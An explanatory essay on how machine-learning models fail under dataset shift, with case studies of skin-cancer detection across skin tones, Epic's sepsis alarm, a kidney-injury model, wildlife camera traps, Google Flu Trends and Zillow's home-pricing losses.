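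In *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) used a newer dataset, Milk10K, which pairs a dermoscopic image with an ordinary close-up for each of 5,240 lesions. They divided the lesions into five skin-tone groups and tested GPT-5.2 on 92 from each. They report broadly consistent performance, with no systematic decline on darker skin, but their figures for telling malignant from benign lesions on dermoscopic images vary more between groups than that description suggests.

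| GPT-5.2 on Milk10K (calculated from the published percentages) | Two darkest groups | Three lighter groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81% | 42% |
| Specificity | 50% | 59% |
| Average of the two | 66% | 50% |

The model did better on the darker skin than on the rest, where it did only as well as guessing. That counts against the claim that programs always do worse on dark skin, but it does not make the model dependable. The model did better at including the right diagnosis in its top three, with an accuracy of 62% to 70% in every group.

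Bhagwat and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 656 DDI images in early 2026. Gemini was better at naming the disease, but both models raised many false alarms. When a lesion was counted as flagged if any of a model's three suggestions was a cancer, specificity was 42.5% for ChatGPT and 22.9% for Gemini. Gemini was less accurate on cancers on dark skin than on those on lighter skin. As with the older algorithms, the rarer types of cancer in DDI's dark-skin group may explain some of this difference.

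They also tested whether telling ChatGPT the patient's Fitzpatrick skin type helped. The correct type did not improve accuracy. Describing a light-skinned patient as dark-skinned, or the reverse, made ChatGPT leave the true cancer off its list more often. The reported statistics are consistent with ChatGPT missing ten cancers it had previously listed and listing two it had previously missed, out of 97, so this result needs confirming in a larger sample.

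Specialised models have been improving too. HealthDay's *Performance of AI human readers compared for skin lesion diagnosis* reports on a 2026 study of 1,117 cases, including rare and atypical lesions. A recent model pretrained on large image collections was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 56.7% for an older network and 74.2% for doctors with more than ten years' experience. But average accuracy can improve without improving for every group. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that SkinGPT-R1, which was designed to be fair across skin tones, was only 41.4% accurate on Fitzpatrick 17k for the group on which it did worst.

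### Too few cancers to check a product

Regulators have authorised products before the makers could show how well those products work on dark skin. In January 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that analyses light reflected from a lesion rather than a photograph of it. The agency required the company to test the device further after launch, including in patient groups that had few melanomas in the original studies.

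Such tests need many patients because the cancers are rare. DDI has only 48 cancers on dark skin, far fewer than the 150 to 200 that Kelly and colleagues thought necessary in breast screening, and two thirds of the 48 are uncommon types. Milk10K is about eight times as large as DDI, but only 111 of its lesions, benign and malignant together, are in the two darkest of its six skin-tone categories.

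## Sepsis alarms: a model in hundreds of hospitals that few had tested locally

Most clinics see too few skin cancers on dark skin to test a program on their own patients, but sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is common enough that a large hospital could test an alarm within months. Hospitals still commonly install sepsis alarms without a local test, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the most widely used alarms in the United States. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells the software in which more than half of American hospitals keep their patient records.

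### From score to alert

Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies items in the record, such as age, laboratory results and drug orders, by fixed weights, then converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes throughout the patient's stay.

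Each hospital chooses its own alert threshold, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes two Houston emergency departments that used 6. Doctors and nurses there got a pop-up warning when they opened the chart of a patient whose score was at or above the threshold. The warning could come late even if the score had risen in time, because it appeared only when someone opened the chart.

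### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The published totals give the following results at a threshold of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
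|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already given most of these patients antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have speeded up.

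Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

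The complaint about the threshold is weak. Six was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan used it for its real alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases missed at six, and no choice of threshold changes the AUC. The point about the 183 patients is stronger, since a hospital might reasonably accept 38 checks to treat one case of sepsis sooner. But patients benefit only if staff still respond to alerts after so many false ones.

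### Different definitions of sepsis

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side decided who had sepsis and when it began, as Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which rely more on signs of illness in the record. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered billing codes an imprecise measure of who has sepsis.

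Changing the definition of sepsis can change the AUC even when the hospital, patients and model stay the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, using the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They scored 198,494 encounters once and compared the scores with three definitions.

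| Definition | Main use | Patients with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare quality reports | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The AUC varied by 0.09 across the rows of this table only because the researchers counted different patients as septic and dated the onset of sepsis differently, not because of dataset shift. An earlier onset leaves the model with less information, which may be why the AUC was lowest for the Adult Sepsis Event.

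Dutta and colleagues also cite a test of the first version at another hospital, in which Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, as Epic had. The model's AUC there was 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. The choice of sepsis label therefore probably explains a good part of the disagreement over the Michigan result, but not all of it, because the first version's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 when Wong, Currey and colleagues applied one definition, Sepsis-3, at four health systems.

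Labels can also undergo a real shift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give an example from American billing in the supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal that lists many kinds of shift. When Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the recorded death rate fell, because hospitals had begun to code similar patients differently. This is a concept shift for a model trained on billing codes.

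### Antibiotic orders as a clue

The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Once the orders enter the patient's record, the score rises, and the software warns the doctor about a patient they are already treating. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

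Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model depended on such information. For 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, they took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
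| Whole stay, including after sepsis began | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Lactate builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably encode clinicians' suspicion that a patient has sepsis.

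The 0.47 is a harsh estimate. Scores from early in a stay use fewer test results, so sepsis is harder for any model to predict then. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission. Patients without sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours, so many of them probably had much longer to reach a high score. But even if the true figure is somewhat higher, the model was of little use to a doctor who did not yet suspect sepsis.

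This shortcut, like the chest drain in pneumothorax, exists at every hospital, so an ordinary external test may miss it. The shortcut also makes the model sensitive to changes in routine. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues cites research in which the timing of the order was more predictive than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests. If a hospital starts ordering a test for everyone as part of a standard bundle, scores may rise even though the patients are no sicker.

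Results from Houston also suggest that alerts came too late. Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 emergency visits in 2023. Within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after the sepsis began, and the median warning time was zero minutes. However, the alerts were live and may have prompted some of the antibiotics and cultures that the study used to define sepsis.

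An alarm with a poor AUC can still be useful in practice. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial in which emergency staff could see Epic's warnings for some patients but not for others. MetroHealth reports that the patients whose warnings were visible to staff got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial tested the alarm together with the staff's response, so another hospital might not get the same benefit just by switching the software on.

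### Sicker patients and later years

The model's performance also varied with the patients each hospital treated. Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

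A higher rate of sepsis cannot lower the AUC by itself, so the patients must have differed in other ways. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of cancer, other illnesses and the sepsis rate, because hospitals with more of one often have more of the others.

Sepsis models can also deteriorate over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the change of period would lead to about one more missed case and seven more false alarms at a risk threshold of 10%.

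### Alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

The pandemic caused a much faster change. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the University of Michigan admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported too many sepsis alerts and the hospital switched the alerts off. Finlayson and colleagues, who included the chair of the hospital's AI committee, attribute the problem to dataset shift. COVID-19 had caused a concept shift, because fever was no longer as strong a sign of bacterial sepsis.

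In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

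Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. That alone could have raised the percentage to at most 14%, which is the original 953 alerts a day divided among 6,634 patients, assuming none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before or had a new disease.

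These figures confirm the nurses' reports of more alerts, but the study did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Some COVID-19 patients were deteriorating and needed urgent attention. But Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed their response to the alarm around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might have led staff to follow the wrong routine.

The many extra alarms made the problem obvious without a statistical test. A shift that lowered the scores would have been harder to spot, because nurses cannot report alerts they don't receive. Switching off the alarm was only a temporary fix, and Michigan later used the first version for alerts again until it adopted the second in November 2024.

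### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that the company adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, which had not existed when it developed the first model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. The new version combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors of the earlier ones, so it can capture combinations of signs that a weighted sum would miss.

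Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. For each system, they found the threshold at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
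| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site and depended much less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When the researchers excluded scores generated after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found a similar result for antibiotics and cultures. But when they excluded scores generated after the first lactate order, the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so the model may still depend partly on clinicians' behaviour.

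A single threshold would not suit all four systems. If they all used 25, the value Epic recommends for a first evaluation, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of cases, because it needed a threshold of 14 to catch that many. The other three would catch more than 60%, but with more false alarms than the table shows. The scores are not probabilities, and local training makes the model slightly different at each site, so a score of 25 in Michigan may not correspond to the same risk as a score of 25 in Atlanta. Mammography programs needed separate thresholds for different machines for a similar reason.

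MetroHealth had the best AUC and specificity of the four, but Oregon had a higher positive predictive value because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

The model did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Patients who develop sepsis later in a hospital stay often have other serious illnesses, which make the early signs harder to recognise. The differences in performance between sites may therefore come as much from the patients as from the software.

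The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

All four systems had trained the model locally, so the study cannot show how much the training helped. The alerts were also live, and could have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

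### Counting patients or counting predictions

The AUC of a repeated alarm also depends on whether researchers evaluate it per patient or per prediction. Most of the figures above use one score per patient, usually the highest. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (June 2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues compared this method with assessing predictions throughout the stay. They ran the second version of the model silently, without local training, during 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston.

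For the count by patient, the researchers took each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, and everyone else's highest score of the whole stay. For the count by prediction, they started two hours after admission and checked every hour whether a high recent score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. They calculated the AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results.

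| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

If a patient triggers an alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the first method leaves out the alert because it covers only the last eight hours before onset. The second counts it as a false alarm, as would probably a nurse who checked the patient on Monday and found no sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

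Other researchers found smaller drops when they evaluated individual predictions. Wong, Currey and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Local training may explain part of the difference, but the hourly averaging probably matters too. At the Boston hospitals, both high scores and sepsis were most common soon after arrival. When researchers pool all hours, giving higher scores to new arrivals raises a model's AUC, even if the model cannot tell which of them will develop sepsis. Pooling data from two hospitals inflated the pneumonia model's AUC in a similar way.

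The more useful count depends on what the hospital does with the alert. If staff put flagged patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay, the figures per patient are a reasonable guide. If each alert calls a nurse to the bedside, the figures per prediction are closer to the nurse's experience. Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off to spare staff repeated warnings. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones.

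### A kidney model trained mostly on men

In 2019 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI company, published a model that predicts acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) up to 48 hours ahead. They trained and tested it on the records of more than 700,000 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It predicted 56% of the episodes that occurred in hospital, with two false alerts for each true one. But about 94% of the patients were men, so the overall results showed little about how well the model worked for women.

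In 2022 Jie Cao and colleagues rebuilt the main parts of the model, trained it on a similar group of veterans, and tested it on veterans and on patients at a large academic hospital. It did worse for women in both groups. For milder kidney injury, the predicted risks were poorly calibrated for women, and for severe injury, the model also ranked women by risk less accurately than it ranked men.

Updating the model with data from the academic hospital, which treated similar numbers of men and women, largely closed the gap there. However, the updated model still did worse for female veterans than for male veterans, so a shortage of women in the training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Female veterans may differ from other female patients in ways that the hospital's data did not cover, so a fix that works at one site still needs to be tested at others.

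## Outside medicine: wildlife cameras, flu searches and house prices

Hospitals often find out late, or never, whether a model's output was right. For example, a breast cancer that a program missed may take years to appear. In three well-known cases outside medicine, the correct answers, or ground truth, took about a month to arrive for photographs of wild animals, one to two weeks for flu and several months for house prices.

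### Wildlife cameras: the same animals in a new place

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which take pictures when they detect heat or motion. A single study can use hundreds of cameras, and experts have to sort the pictures by species. A program trained on pictures from a few cameras could save much of that work, but only if it also recognises animals in pictures from the others.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested how well a standard image-recognition network works on pictures from new wildlife cameras. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest and trained the network on pictures that ten of the cameras had taken on even-numbered days. They then tested it on pictures the same ten cameras had taken on odd-numbered days, and on pictures from nine other cameras. All the cameras were in one region with the same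 wildlife, so the main differences were in the camera and its surroundings.

| Share classified wrongly | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, using the most confident answer from each burst of pictures | 7.1% | 15.8% |

The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so prevalence shift probably does not explain the gap.

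A camera trap stays in one place, so the same rocks and bushes appear in all its pictures. Each camera also photographs its own mix of animals. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that, across 546 cameras, the two most common kinds of animal at a camera made up about 71% of its pictures on average. If most of one camera's training pictures show opossums, a network can label most of them correctly by recognising the rocks and answering "opossum". At a new camera this clue is missing, or misleading if the place resembles an old one. The pneumonia model had a similar clue in the look of each hospital's X-rays.

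Cropping removed most of the background and cut the gap in error rate between familiar and new cameras from 22 percentage points to 11. But the error rate on cropped images was still more than twice as high at new cameras as at familiar ones, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. The crops still differ in lighting, viewing angle and type of flash. Cropping also more than halved the error rate at familiar cameras, probably because many animals are small in the frame, so the experiment does not show how much the network relied on the background.

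Beery and colleagues found that training on more pictures from the same cameras hardly improved accuracy at new cameras. For cropped pictures, accuracy rose from 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures to 83.4% with all of them. Training the network to ignore which camera had taken a picture did not improve accuracy.

Finding animals carried over to new cameras much better than naming them did. On bursts of pictures, a program that only drew a box around each animal scored about 85% at both familiar and new cameras, on a measure that combines missed animals and false detections. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a way to use this difference, in which a general program finds the animal and a regional model then names it. It also recommends testing any such model at unseen sites before relying on it.

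The gap remains with many more training cameras. iWildCam, a dataset in the WILDS collection, has training pictures from 243 cameras and test pictures from 48 others, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). The usual metric is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. *WILDS* reports a macro F1 of 47.0 on new pictures from the training cameras and 31.0 on pictures from the others. The WILDS team did not train a comparison model on the unseen cameras, so part of the difference may be because their pictures were harder to classify. Many species also have ten or fewer test pictures, which makes their scores unreliable.

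Newer models do better at some cameras than at others. Jeon and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2, a model that can name more than 800,000 species, without tuning it for any camera. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 of the 546 cameras but between 50% and 80% at another 162. The test was fairly lenient because the researchers cropped the pictures and gave the model a list of the species expected at each camera. The model's confidence only roughly predicted where it would do badly. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a study of night-time pictures from Japanese farmland and woods, still calls the loss of accuracy at unseen locations a central challenge.

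### When correcting the model makes it worse

Pictures from a single camera also change as plants grow and animals come and go with the seasons. Biologists in the 2018 study collected the memory cards once a month, and an expert can usually identify the animal in a picture, so a project with enough staff could check and correct its model within weeks.

Jeon and colleagues simulated this at 20 cameras. They repeatedly updated BioCLIP 2 with all the labelled pictures so far, each time testing it on pictures from the next period, usually a month.

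| Version of the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.8% |
| Ordinary retraining on all earlier pictures | 53.2% |
| Retraining that allows for rare species and changes few weights | 82.2% |
| The same method, with training pictures from the whole period | 90.4% |

Ordinary retraining made the model much worse, because some species had appeared only a few times and the next month's animals often differed from the last month's. The better method allows for the species mix during training. If *n*(c) is the number of training pictures of species *c* and *s*(c) is the model's score for it, the method calculates

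probability of species *y* = *n*(y) × e^*s*(y) ÷ [sum over all species *c* of *n*(c) × e^*s*(c)]

The counts account for how common each species was, so the scores don't need to reflect it. In use, the model leaves out the counts and picks the species with the highest score. This is close to the Bayes correction for prevalence shift, but it happens during training.

The last row of the table is an upper limit because it uses future pictures. Jeon and colleagues also looked for a way to predict whether an update would help, but their simple methods did about as well as guessing.

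Researchers found the problem with new locations by testing on cameras whose images they had kept out of training, not from user complaints. Google's flu estimates, however, failed in public.

### How Google Flu Trends turned searches into flu

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008. It used people's web searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The CDC already published that figure each week, but it was one to two weeks late, while Google's estimates were about a day behind.

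Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a study by Google and CDC staff, describe the method. Google counted how often people made each of the 50 million most common searches, week by week. A program then selected the searches whose rises and falls best matched the CDC's figures. The original model used the top 45, and converted them into an estimate with a simple formula:

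log-odds of a flu-like visit = *a* + *b* × log-odds of a flu-related search

Google estimated *a* and *b* from past seasons, so the formula works only if a given volume of searches still corresponds to the same amount of flu. *Mistaken Analysis* (Lazer, 2014) identifies this assumption as one of the tool's underlying problems, because both the search technology and people's use of it were changing.

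### The outbreak it missed and the one it exaggerated

In spring 2009 a new H1N1 flu virus spread through the United States, but Flu Trends showed almost no sign of it. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten seasons of Flu Trends estimates with official data. The last column below gives the ratio between the two totals for illness above the normal seasonal level, so 1 would be a perfect match.

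| | Official peak | Flu Trends peak | Flu Trends excess ÷ official excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, United States | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 |
| Spring 2009, New York City | 14.3% | 1.4% | 0.02 |
| Autumn 2009, United States (revised model) | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012/13, United States (revised model) | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 |

Google's choice of searches partly explains the miss. Searches about complications, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, made up 48% of the original model's search volume, and people made fewer of them in the pandemic than expected for the amount of illness. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures closely. The virus had also arrived in spring, while the training data contained only ordinary seasonal flu. This was a concept shift, since the same number of searches now corresponded to more illness. Cook and colleagues note that people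 with mild symptoms were more willing to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic, which may have slightly shifted the official figure too.

Public health officials soon noticed that their local figures differed from Google's. Google launched a revised model on 24 September, nearly five months after the official count jumped in the week ending 2 May. It used about 160 searches and included data from the pandemic's first months. That autumn it followed the national figures well, although it still underestimated the excess by about a quarter.

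Cook and colleagues concluded that both versions had performed well, because their estimates were highly correlated with the official ones over 2009 as a whole. But correlation, like AUC, does not measure whether estimates are the right size. If every estimate were half the true figure, the correlation would still be perfect. They also reported that the original model's typical error had tripled. For the spring wave alone, they found a correlation of only 0.29 after excluding two weeks of intense news coverage. Olson and colleagues, who did not describe such an exclusion, found that the original model explained 91% of the week-to-week variation in the national figures, even though it had missed nearly all the excess illness.

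The revised model later failed in the opposite direction. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* also reports that at the peak of the 2012/13 season, the model put flu-like visits at 10.6% when the official figure was 6.1%, and that its peak came three weeks late. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) calculated in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

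### Three explanations for the errors

Lazer and colleagues discuss overfitting, changes in what people searched for, and changes that Google made to the search engine.

Google had 50 million searches to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, so some searches were bound to fit by chance. Others fitted because they were seasonal. Google's staff had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which is played in the flu season. Lazer and colleagues call the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector". Google had checked for overfitting by testing the model on one held-back season, and it did well. But that season was also an ordinary one, so a model that partly detected winter could still pass. Like the X-ray models, the flu model relied partly on a shortcut, which explains its failure in spring 2009 better than its later overestimates.

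Lazer and colleagues accept that alarming news reports may have contributed to the 2012/13 overestimates by leading healthy people to search for flu. This is the usual explanation, but it does not account for estimates that were too high for more than two years.

They think changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 that it had begun to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Someone with a cold might then search for flu because Google had suggested it, so flu searches would rise even if flu cases did not.

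Two facts support this explanation. The long run of overestimates began about two months after the first of these announcements, and searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors. But this evidence is indirect, because Google never published the model's search terms. Lazer and colleagues had to look for similar terms with another Google tool, and nobody outside the company could test what the model would have estimated without the changes.

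### A correction that was available every week

Google could have reduced the errors without knowing their cause, because the official figures arrived within two weeks and one week's error was a good predictor of the next week's. A forecast based only on old CDC figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends. Combining the two and correcting for recent errors reduced the average error to 0.23. So the searches were useful, but only when someone kept adjusting the formula.

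Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its models every year, but according to Lazer and colleagues, the 2009 American model ran until October 2013, when Google announced a few changes. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, reports that Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### Zillow's account of its losses

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes directly from their owners in 2018. Through a programme called Zillow Offers, it made cash offers set by an algorithm and a team of analysts, then renovated the homes and resold them. The company therefore had to forecast prices three to six months ahead, its chief executive, Rich Barton, said in remarks quoted by Fortune (2021).

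On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had written down its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes that summer for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it was still going to buy. Barton said house prices had been far harder to forecast than the company expected. Inman (2021) quotes him as saying that the error rate was "far more volatile than we thought possible".

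The errors went in both directions. On its earnings call that day, Zillow Group (2021) said that its return per home had been 5.76% in the second quarter and would be between −5% and −7% in the fourth. Its target was to stay within 2% of breaking even.

These figures fit a model that lags behind its market. When prices rise faster than expected, its offers are too low, so the company buys fewer homes but makes a good profit on each. When growth slows, its offers are too high. Zillow had missed its buying targets by June 2021 because its algorithms underestimated price growth, according to court documents described in Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. Such a change in the market would be a concept shift, in which the same house sells for a different price than before.

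The market then cooled. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures on homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, the range where Zillow seems to have bought most. Sales of these homes were 48% higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but year-over-year growth later fell to about 3%. These figures probably exaggerate how sharply conditions changed, because they measure sales rather than prices and the pandemic had depressed sales in spring 2020. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* includes an outside economist's view that COVID had broken the models.

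### Was the model to blame?

Investors who sued Zillow gave a different explanation. An August 2024 court ruling, reproduced in Zillow's request for the Supreme Court to hear the case (Zillow Group, 2026), summarises their allegations. By early 2021 Zillow was buying fewer homes than its competitors, so it started a plan internally called "Project Ketchup". Managers raised the algorithm's prices by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow told investors that better pricing models and strong demand were responsible. It also cut what it paid contractors, many of whom then turned down its work, so homes waited longer for renovation and resale.

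A rough calculation shows that price increases of this size could explain much of the loss. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The $304 million write-down comes to about $31,400 per home bought, or roughly 8% of the average price of the homes it sold that quarter, which was about $387,000. If the algorithm's prices had been right and managers had added 7% to all of them, that would explain most of the loss. But 7% is the highest figure alleged, not the average. And if the algorithm's prices were too low at first, as the missed targets suggest, some of the increase only corrected them.

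Zillow's scale made any forecasting error more expensive. At the summer's rate of buying, it would acquire between 9,700 and 19,400 homes in the three to six months before it learned what the first of them would sell for. The renovation backlog made this worse, because Zillow had to forecast prices further ahead for homes waiting for a builder. Zillow had blamed the backlog and limited capacity when it stopped making new purchases in mid-October.

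Sellers also influenced which of the model's errors cost money. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and the model values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000. Its average error is zero. But if the company offers those amounts and both owners know what their homes are worth, only the second will sell, and the company overpays by $20,000 on the one home it buys. Testing the model on all homes would not reveal this problem, because the homes a company buys are not a random sample of those it values.

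Both accounts come from interested parties. Zillow's executives had reason to blame an unpredictable market, and the investors had to show that the company had hidden something. Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed the manual price increases until later in November 2021, which implies that it did make some, but no trial has established how large they were or what they cost. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If the court approves the settlement, a trial is unlikely to decide between the two accounts.

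The forecasts were most likely wrong, but Zillow's decisions to pay more and buy faster seem to have determined much of the cost. This makes the case weaker evidence of harm from dataset shift than Flu Trends, whose estimates anyone could compare with the official figures.

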